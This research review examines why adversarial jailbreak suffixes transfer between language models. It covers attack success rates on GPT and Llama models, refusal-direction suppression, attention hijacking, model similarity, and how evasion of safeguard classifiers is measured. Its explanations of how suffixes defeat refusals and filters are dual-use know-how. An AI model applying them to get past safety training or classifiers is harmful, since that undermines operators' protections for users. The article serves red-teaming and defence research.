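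Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can try many suffixes instead of only the best one. With ordinary GCG, Huang and colleagues' best suffix worked on 20% of requests to GPT-3.5, but for 70% of requests, at least one of their 50 suffixes worked. The IRIS prompts succeeded on 54% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini when the attacker could use only the best one, and on 88% with all 50.

Rajput and Subramanyam measured this effect directly on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. If each suffix has the same chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* works is

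$$P_N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A single suffix worked on 5% of the requests. Putting *p* = 0.05 into the formula gives rates close to those they observed:

| Suffixes tried per request | Observed success | Formula with *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The 5% figure is based on only five successes, so an exact match between the predicted and observed rates would be a coincidence. The observed rates probably fall below the predictions at 50 and 100 attempts because some requests are harder than others, and most later attempts go to the hard ones. Even so, repetition alone can explain most of the rise from 5% to 96%.

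By the same arithmetic, an average success rate of 0.6% per suffix would be enough to produce the 45% on GPT-4o if all requests were equally hard. The true average could be higher, since many of the suffixes may have worked on a few easy requests.

The single-suffix rate is more relevant when an attacker can try only a few suffixes. If a company suspends accounts after a few suspicious prompts, for example, an attacker may never get to the hundredth suffix. An attacker who has many accounts or has downloaded the target can easily make 100 attempts, so the any-suffix rate is more relevant there.

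### Why rates for the same target disagree

All four studies that give rates for commercial models tested some version of GPT-3.5. The results in the table below range from 20% to 99%.

| Study and attack | Source models | Suffixes tried per request | Judge | Success on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, GCG | Vicuna | 1, the better of 2 | Researchers' rule | 34.3% |
| Zou and colleagues, GCG | Vicuna and Guanaco | 1 | Researchers' rule | 47.4% |
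| Zou and colleagues, GCG | Vicuna and Guanaco | Up to 4 | Researchers' rule | 86.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, GCG | Llama 3 | 1 | HarmBench classifier | 46.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, improved attack | Llama 3 | 1 | HarmBench classifier | 72.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, GCG | Llama 3 | 1, the best of 50 | Llama Guard 2 | 20% |
| Huang and colleagues, GCG | Llama 3 | 50 | Llama Guard 2 | 70% |
| Huang and colleagues, IRIS with AutoDAN | Llama 3 | 1, the best of 50 | Llama Guard 2 | 90% |
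| Rajput and Subramanyam, SALSA | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 99% |

The number of attempts explains some of the spread, but two of the entries used GCG on Llama 3 with one suffix per request and got 46.8% and 20%. Yang and colleagues optimised each suffix over 20 requests and adjusted the target opening to suit Llama 3, while Huang and colleagues optimised each on a single request. Either difference could have helped Yang and colleagues' attack. The two groups also used different test requests, and the 46.8% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 18 points over three runs.

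The choice of source models can matter even more. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco to their source models, success on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, although it fell slightly on GPT-4. Rajput and Subramanyam saw a similar jump with AmpleGCG-Plus, an older suffix generator. It succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o with suffixes from Llama 2 alone, and on 22% when its sources also included Vicuna and Guanaco. Within each comparison, the attacker had the same or nearly the same number of attempts per request.

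Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This is plausible, but suffixes can clearly transfer without that connection. Yang and colleagues' ordinary GCG strings, optimised on Llama 2 or Llama 3, succeeded on 57.3% and 46.8% of requests to GPT-3.5 respectively, more than the 34.3% that Zou and colleagues got from Vicuna alone. The studies used different test requests and versions of GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 may have been easy to attack with suffixes from almost any model.

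Some targets are easier to attack than the source. When Huang and colleagues tried each GCG suffix only on the request it was optimised for, the suffixes succeeded 2% of the time on Llama 3, where they were optimised, and 44% of the time on a Mistral model. Mistral might have answered some of those requests without a suffix, which is why a no-suffix baseline like the first row of Zou and colleagues' results is useful. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Yang and colleagues' improved attack succeeded on 21.0% of requests when transferred from Llama 3 to Llama 2, and on 5.2% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

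The choice of judge is another source of disagreement. Two members of Boreiko's team labelled 2,000 answers by hand and compared their labels with those of several automatic judges. The HarmBench classifier missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4% of the other answers as successes. Llama Guard 2 missed 13% and wrongly counted 10%. If half of a model's answers were successful jailbreaks, the measured success rate would be 43% with the HarmBench classifier and 48.5% with Llama Guard 2. This 5.5-point gap is much smaller than most of those in the table.

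Other pairs of judges disagree more. Rajput and Subramanyam scored one older attack, which doesn't use suffixes, at 28% with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 65% with the HarmBench judge. For each of two attacks, they also had four researchers rate 20 answers that the automatic judge had counted as successes. Answers to the AmpleGCG-Plus suffixes averaged 3.62 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.62 for SALSA. Two attacks can therefore have the same success rate even though one produces more answers that barely address the request.

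### Old targets and newer ones

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o date from 2022 and 2024, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models. A 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 shows that a suffix attack can transfer to a commercial model, but it is weak evidence of how often one would work on a current model.

Newer models are not always harder to attack. The IRIS prompts succeeded on 52% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4, but on 76% of those to the newer GPT-4o and 86% of those to GPT-4o-mini. The order was the same on HarmBench, where the rates were 26%, 56% and 73%. Claude 2, however, resisted suffixes that often worked on Claude 1.

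The kind of attack may explain part of these mixed results. Boreiko and colleagues ran several attacks directly on different generations of Llama. GCG's success rate fell from 36% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 10% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while the rate for an attack that combines a hand-written template with random search rose from 82% to 97%. They suspect that Meta trained the later model to withstand gibberish. If other developers did the same, transfer rates for pure GCG suffixes would fall over time, while those for attacks built around readable prose might not. This would fit the results on GPT-4o, where ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and ordinary AutoDAN on 56%.

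Success rates for commercial services are also hard to interpret because they may reflect both the model and its surrounding filters. Huang and colleagues noticed that something in OpenAI's interface, probably an input filter, rejected some of their prompts before they reached o1, so their success rate is probably lower than it would be for the model alone. A company can add or change such a filter without changing the model's name, so a later test of the "same" model may give a different rate.

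The newest targets with reported rates in these experiments are o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model, both released in early 2025. None of the experiments tested a model released in 2026. Even SALSA, published that year, used GPT-4o as its hardest commercial target.

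## Why do some suffixes transfer and others not?

A low loss on the source model doesn't reliably identify the suffixes that transfer, so researchers have looked for an explanation inside the models. Some measure how a suffix changes the internal activity associated with refusal. Others test whether models that process ordinary text similarly are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Much of the evidence about suffixes concerns universality (whether one suffix works across many harmful requests) rather than transfer between models.

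### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is often thousands of numbers long and can represent a point in a space with one dimension per number. The difference between two lists then gives a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that goes with refusing in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

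$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (6, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (5, 0), so the refusal direction points along the first coordinate. The researchers computed this difference at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions.

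To test the direction, they erased it from the activations of models that had refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The models then refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions made them refuse those too. One model, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

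Adversarial suffixes appear to work on the same direction. Arditi and colleagues found that the suffixes suppress it as the model processes the prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes this as having the same effect as erasing the direction, but through the input instead of by editing the activations.

A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed, although steering a model along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarises two other studies. In one, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. In the other, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness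 from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing it. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones may mix these two directions.

### Which suffixes work on new requests?

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested how well the refusal direction predicts a suffix's success on Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). For each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, they ran GCG from 100 random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimised for, or 990,000 combinations per model. A Llama 3 model judged the answers, and a human checker agreed with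 98.65% of its labels in a sample of 2,000.

Most of this experiment measures universality, although Ball and colleagues call it transfer within a model. They examined four possible predictors:

- **Refusal connectivity:** how far the activations for the request alone extend along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push:** how much that amount falls when the suffix is added.
- **Orthogonal shift:** how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.
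- **Semantic similarity:** how close the new request is in meaning to the one the suffix was made for.

Suppose a harmful request in the two-number example has activations (6, 2), and a suffix changes them to (2, 5). If the refusal direction has length 1 and points along the first coordinate, the request's refusal connectivity is 6, the suffix push is 6 − 2 = 4, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

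Ball and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression to estimate how the first three features affect the probability *P* that a suffix works on a request:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 O + \text{interactions} + u_{\text{request}} + u_{\text{suffix}}$$

Here *C* is refusal connectivity, *S* is suffix push and *O* is orthogonal shift. The interactions let the effect of one feature depend on another. The two *u* terms account for some requests being easier than others and some suffixes being stronger, with a further allowance for suffixes that came from the same source request. Without them, one very easy request could count as thousands of independent successes.

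| Coefficient | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Each feature is scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. On Llama 3.2, a one-unit increase in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by *e*^1.06, or about 2.9. For an average request and suffix, this raises the predicted chance of success from about 0.14% to 0.41%, so most attacks can still fail even when a feature is a strong predictor of success. On Qwen, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 21.

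Suffix push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity had a larger one. Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. By itself, it was associated with greater success on all four models, but its coefficient became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 once the regression included suffix push. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably also tend to cause a larger orthogonal shift, which would make the shift look more helpful than it is.

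Semantic similarity was a weak predictor of transfer. In separate regressions, its coefficient ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, and it never accounted for more than about 5% of the variation. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Suffixes optimised for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests, but on 79% of requests about illegal activities and 100% of those about misinformation. Some of those requests may have been easier to jailbreak.

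The Mistral experiment is further evidence against using loss as a guide. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 succeeded on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for suffixes with a lower loss. Mistral models are easy to jailbreak, so higher-loss suffixes may not do better on better-defended models, but the result fits the idea that forcing one exact opening can make a suffix too specialised.

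Ball and colleagues followed the regressions with two interventions. In the first, they had Vicuna reword each request ten times and found that versions with lower refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlation between the change in connectivity and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, and the stronger of these accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

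They also changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward suffix push, and tried six strengths of reward. The ordinary loss gave 552 successes in 40,000 combinations of suffix and request (1.4%), and the best of the six strengths gave 855 (2.1%). The two strongest rewards did worse than ordinary GCG. In a smaller test of 2,000 combinations, rewarding orthogonal shift instead of suffix push raised successes from 29 to 53. Because the researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results, both gains are probably somewhat overstated.

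They have much less evidence about transfer between models. They tried Llama 3.2's suffixes on Qwen and Qwen's on Llama 3.2, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, suffix push again predicted success, with a coefficient of 1.34. In the other direction, no feature had a significant effect, probably because so few suffixes worked. The regression supports the account for transfer in one direction between one pair of models.

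Huang and colleagues' IRIS results are better evidence that refusal-related activity matters for transfer, because GCG suffixes worked more often on GPT-4o when they were also optimised to reduce this activity in the source model.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif traced the effect of gibberish suffixes to attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A chat model receives each conversation inside a template, whose last few tokens mark where the model's answer should begin. The suffix comes immediately before these tokens.

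The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of a small Gemma 2 model and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. Blocking the flow to the final template tokens almost always made the attack fail, while blocking it to other groups only occasionally did. To test whether the suffix needed this route only to produce the agreeable opening, they supplied the opening themselves and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the previously successful attacks still failed.

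They also ran the experiment in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from each success into its paired failure. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt still contained the suffix that hadn't worked. The information at those few tokens is therefore usually enough to produce the jailbreak.

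To compare suffixes, the researchers measured how much of this information comes from each part of the prompt. Attention adds up a contribution from every earlier token. If **Y** is the total that arrives at the last template token and **Y**ᵢ is the contribution of token *i*, the dominance of a group of tokens *T* is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{Y}_i\right)\cdot\mathbf{Y}}{\lVert\mathbf{Y}\rVert^2}$$

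Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), and the request and the rest of the prompt each contribute (0.5, −0.5). The total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75, so three quarters of what reaches the last token comes from the suffix. The request and the rest of the prompt each have a dominance of 0.125.

GCG suffixes had at least 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreak instructions, and in some layers the harmful request contributed almost nothing. More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes at one of the later layers. The relationship persisted when the researchers measured dominance only on attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

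They then tried to change dominance. To strengthen attacks, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix. To weaken attacks, they left the suffixes unchanged and scaled down the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens.

| Model | Universality with ordinary GCG | Universality with dominance rewarded | GCG success without the defence | GCG success with the defence |
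|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The paper describes the gain in universality as up to fivefold. In these averages, the largest gain is about 4.5-fold, on Llama 3.1, where ordinary GCG suffixes were very weak. The gain on Qwen was only about 10%.

The defence cut attack success by more than half on all three models. It lowered scores by no more than 2.2 percentage points on a test of ordinary instructions and 1.0 point on a test of general knowledge. But the attack prompts used existing GCG suffixes, optimised without the defence in place, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the defence would withstand an adaptive attack, such as one that spreads its influence over many weaker contributions.

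Dominance could also explain the movement away from refusal. If most of the information reaching the final tokens comes from the suffix, little of the harmful request gets there to trigger a refusal. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif favour this interpretation, but leave it to later work to determine which directions a dominant suffix strengthens. They also compared suffixes only by universality, so a highly dominant suffix might still fail on another model.

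### When a push on one model moves another

Suppose a suffix moves the source model's activations 5 units directly against that model's refusal direction. How far the same movement goes against a target model's refusal direction depends on how closely the two directions align. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

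$$\text{target push} = \text{source push} \times \cos\theta$$

A target with a cosine of 0.6 moves 5 × 0.6 = 3 units, and one with a cosine of 0.9 moves 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 units. If it takes a push of 4 units to make either target stop refusing, the suffix transfers only to the second.

Sideways movement has no effect on refusal in the source model, but it can determine whether the suffix transfers. Let the source's refusal direction be (1, 0) and the first target's be (0.6, 0.8), which gives the same cosine of 0.6. If the suffix also moves the activations 4 units against the second coordinate, the push on that target becomes 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2, and the attack works. If it moves them 4 units the other way, the push is 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2, and the attack fails.

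These calculations assume that the models have a common basis, so that each coordinate represents the same thing in both. They also assume that the suffix moves both models' activations by the same amount in the same direction. Real models generally satisfy neither condition. Training can lead two models to store similar information in different coordinates, and models of different sizes may have different numbers of coordinates. Each model also computes its own activations from the text of the suffix, so the same suffix can move the source's and target's activations differently.

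In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on the input, such as changes to text or pixels, can transfer between models, while attacks that directly change a model's internal representation transfer only if the models' representations are geometrically aligned.

They first prove this for a simple case, in which two networks always give the same output for the same input but store their internal numbers in coordinates rotated relative to each other. Changing the input affects both networks identically, but adding the same internal change to both can affect them differently, depending on the rotation. The strongest internal attack of a given size on the first network has an effect on the second that is again cos *θ* times its effect on the first, where *θ* is now the angle between the directions that determine the two networks' outputs.

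For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the average size of this ratio is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.018, so the second network would typically respond less than 2% as strongly as the first, and half the time in the opposite direction.

The proof only shows that attacks on the input transfer perfectly between networks that already behave identically. Actual chat models behave differently from one another, so the proof doesn't establish whether attacks transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested their claim on three kinds of trained model.

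The first experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random training seed. Attacks that changed the pixels generally transferred between classifiers, while attacks that changed the internal layers mostly did not. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much by that layer.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are sequences of embeddings that an attacker adjusts directly and never converts into real tokens. They grouped eight models into three sets whose embeddings had the same number of coordinates, so they could insert a soft prompt made for one model into another in the same set. The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed on the new models. But their strength also varied a lot between repeated runs on the model they were made for, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that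 this limits what they can conclude.

The third test used 16 models that accept both images and text. The researchers optimised a text suffix on two of them and tried it on the other 14. Its success ranged from 0% to 100% within a single attack, with some signs of better transfer to models built on the same language model. Attacks on the input can therefore transfer, but this distinction alone doesn't explain why one suffix transfers and another doesn't.

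Earlier researchers failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models of this type, which seems to contradict the claim, since an image is also an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that the image behaves more like an internal change because each model passes it through its own adapter before the language model receives it. When they bypassed the adapter and optimised the image's representation against the language model alone, the attack transferred.

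Internal attacks can also transfer between closely related models. Soft prompts worked across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model: the original and checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A second similarity measure, which ignores rotation, sometimes reached 0.99 even for independently developed models. Two models can therefore represent information in much the same way but in different bases.

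### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

A text suffix can transfer between models that don't share a basis because each model converts the text into its own coordinates. Transfer may only require that the two models treat the same texts as similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

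They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which other prompts had the closest activations. Their similarity score measures how often two models agree about these neighbours:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}$$

Suppose one model's three nearest neighbours for a question about descaling a kettle are questions about coffee machines, irons and tea, and another model's are questions about coffee machines, irons and baths. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so their similarity for this question is 0.5. Rotating either model's coordinates would not change the score. Using harmless prompts also keeps the measure largely separate from the models' safety training.

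To test transfer, the researchers applied 33 existing jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average harmfulness score on the source model, and calculated how well strength predicted which jailbreaks would work on the target.

The prediction was never poor for highly similar models. For less similar ones, it ranged from poor to good, so high similarity seems to favour transfer but isn't necessary for it. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Related models also share training data and methods, either of which could make them both similar and vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

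Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar. They trained a student model to imitate another model's answers to harmless instructions, without showing it any of that model's responses to harmful ones. They did this for three pairs from different families, and similarity rose in all three. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42.

Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new GCG suffixes optimised on the student. The experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, but it doesn't show why. Training on another model's answers also changes the student's wording and formatting, and the rise in transfer didn't closely follow the rise in measured similarity.

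Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied models that were alike in almost every respect. For each of 25 collections of training data, they took three pretrained models that differed only in the random seed. They made two safety-tuned versions of each model, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for 150 models in all. They sampled 20 answers from each model for each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

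| What two models shared | Correlation between their failure rates | Prompts that reliably worked on both |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate pretraining | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the pretrained model | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The last column gives the share of prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model and did so on the other as well. A new pretraining run changed this share much more than new data did. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of comparisons between models with the same pretrained ancestor, but in only 27% of comparisons between separate pretraining runs on the same data.

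Even the least related of these models had a correlation of 0.779, so they shared much of their vulnerability. But some of it depended on chance differences in pretraining. This dependence could be one reason a suffix fails on a target that looks almost identical to its source, and it fits the strong transfer that researchers often see between fine-tuned versions of one model. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a pretrained model's activations could predict with roughly 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would transfer to its fine-tuned versions.

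Chang and colleagues used models with at most one billion parameters and ready-made prompts instead of optimised suffixes. An optimiser exploits details of its source model, so optimised suffixes might depend even more on the particular run, but the experiment didn't test any. The failure rates also count every response that isn't a refusal, whether or not it is harmful.

### Which findings are causal?

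The competing accounts can be reconciled. Dominance describes how a suffix influences the final tokens, suffix push describes how the activations at those tokens change, and similarity between two models may help explain why the same text has a comparable effect on both. In all three accounts, a suffix's strength depends on the model and the request.

Many of the findings are only correlations, including Ball and colleagues' regressions, the relationship between dominance and universality, and the comparison of Angell and colleagues' 20 models. The experiments below instead changed something and measured the result.

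| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What happened | Did it test transfer between models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | The refusal direction in the activations | Refusals largely disappeared, or appeared for harmless requests | No |
| Ball and colleagues | The reward for suffix push in GCG's loss | Success rose slightly at the best setting | No |
| Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif | The information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens | Attacks failed without it, and copying it restored most of them | No |
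| Huang and colleagues | The penalty for refusal-related activity in the source model | Success on GPT-4o rose | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whether an attack on image classifiers altered pixels or internal layers | Pixel changes transferred much better | Yes, but not with suffixes |
| Angell and colleagues | A student model's training on the target's harmless answers | Transfer to the target rose | Yes |
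| Chang and colleagues | The pretraining run | Models became vulnerable to noticeably different prompts | Yes, but not with suffixes |

The causal evidence is strongest for what happens within a single model. Only two of these experiments changed something in or about the source model and then measured how well suffixes transferred to a different model. Both found an effect, but neither varied the push or the dominance inside the target. Doing so would show more directly whether a suffix fails to transfer because it doesn't move the target far enough from refusal.

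## What does an attack success rate on a safeguard model measure?

For chat models, researchers calculate success rates by counting harmful answers. A safeguard model used as intended outputs a label instead, so researchers must count something else. They don't all count the same event, but they often call the result an attack success rate (ASR).

### One test, five success rates

Suppose a company tests an input classifier on 200 harmful requests. With no attack, the classifier labels 20 of them safe. The company then adds an adversarial suffix to each request, and the classifier labels 100 safe, including the original 20. The chat model gives harmful answers to 60 of those 100, and 40 of those answers are accurate and detailed enough to use.

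| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Success on requests the classifier used to catch | 80 of 180 | 44% |
| Rise in evasion | 50% − 10% | 40 points |
| End-to-end ASR, counting any harmful answer | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| End-to-end ASR, counting only usable answers | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The evasion rate of 50% is the simplest figure, but it includes 20 requests that the safeguard model missed even without an attack. Leaving those out gives 44%, which better measures what the suffixes achieved. The rise of 40 points also accounts for those misses. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports a similar difference between results with and without an attack and calls it the Resilience Gap.

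A rise can understate how many requests the attack got past the classifier. Suppose the suffixes also made the classifier catch 5 of the 20 requests it had missed, while the total labelled safe stayed at 100. The rise would still be 40 points, but the attack would have succeeded on 85 of the 180 requests that the classifier used to catch, or 47%. Only the results for individual requests would show this.

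End-to-end ASR is the closest measure of the harm the company wants to prevent, but it depends on the chat model as well as the classifier. If the company switched to a chat model that refused all 200 requests, end-to-end ASR would fall to zero even though the classifier would be as easy to fool as before. Counting only usable answers lowers the rate further because jailbroken models sometimes give wrong or useless instructions.

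### Thresholds and false alarms

If a safeguard model computes a score, its evasion rate depends on the threshold the operator sets for flagging content. If the operator lowered Shieldstral's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, an attacker would have to push the value for "no" above the value for "yes" by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, whereas any margin was enough before. A suffix that barely flipped the label at the old threshold would fail at the new one. But an attacker who knew about the change could keep optimising until the gap was wide enough, so an adaptive attack might undo some of the improvement.

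A lower threshold also makes the classifier flag more harmless content. If the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags) rose from 1% to 10%, the classifier would block 1,000 of every 10,000 harmless requests instead of 100. A classifier that flagged everything would have an evasion rate of zero but no practical value.

An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Meta's researchers reported both for Prompt Guard 2. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for chat models, similarly pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports both a model's risk score and how often it refuses the harmless prompts.

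### Attempts, suffixes and computing budgets

Repeated attempts affect classifiers and chat models differently. A score-based classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker has to change the text to get a different result. A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once but answer it later. In the invented case, an attacker who kept resubmitting the 100 prompts that pass the classifier could raise end-to-end ASR from 30% towards, but not above, 50%, because the classifier would still block the other 100. Reasoning safeguards such as gpt-oss-safeguard may be less consistent than score-based classifiers if the operator allows some randomness in their reasoning.

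In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must validly measure its quantity.

One of their examples fails the first condition. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one, but they sampled only one answer per request for GCG. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts.

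The two rates therefore don't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment and found that, with one answer per request, success stayed near 20% under almost all settings. It rose substantially only when they took the best of 49 answers and used settings that made the answers more varied. They also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 to each of 160 unmodified requests from another study, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but repeating the unmodified requests clearly worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak method.

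Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewords a request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. On Vicuna, the rewording attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the story attack got only one. When both could collect five, it was 50 points lower. The second comparison also allowed the rewording attack fewer separate searches, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

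Some publishers state how many attempts a success rate covers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, defines its misuse rates as the chance of a break in one attempt.

The meaning of the rate also depends on whether the attacker uses a separate suffix for each request or one suffix for all of them. If the company in the invented case optimised 200 separate suffixes, an evasion rate of 50% would mean that its search succeeded about half the time. If it used one suffix throughout, the 50% would apply only to that suffix. Another run of the same algorithm might produce one that worked on 5% or 90% of the requests, as the uneven results for GCG suffixes suggest. At the same rate, the shared suffix would still be the more practical threat, because anyone who had it could use it without running a search.

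A longer search will usually find more successful suffixes, so an evasion rate applies only to the computing budget used to measure it. A defence might halve the evasion rate on a small budget but make little difference on a large one. FAR.AI avoids choosing a single budget by reporting what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that this cost differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. These estimates still depend on the search method, since a better one would lower them.

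### What can 40 requests show?

Even a perfectly designed test uses only some of the requests that an attacker might send. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

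Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of requests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the test many times with new requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Observed rate | 95% interval with 40 requests | 95% interval with 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 9% | 0% to 2% |
| 10% | 4% to 23% | 7% to 15% |
| 50% | 35% to 65% | 43% to 57% |
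| 100% | 91% to 100% | 98% to 100% |

With 40 requests, each success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Forty requests are enough to distinguish an attack that almost always works from one that almost never does, but too few to show that a safeguard is nearly impenetrable, because zero successes in 40 is still compatible with a true evasion rate of 9%.

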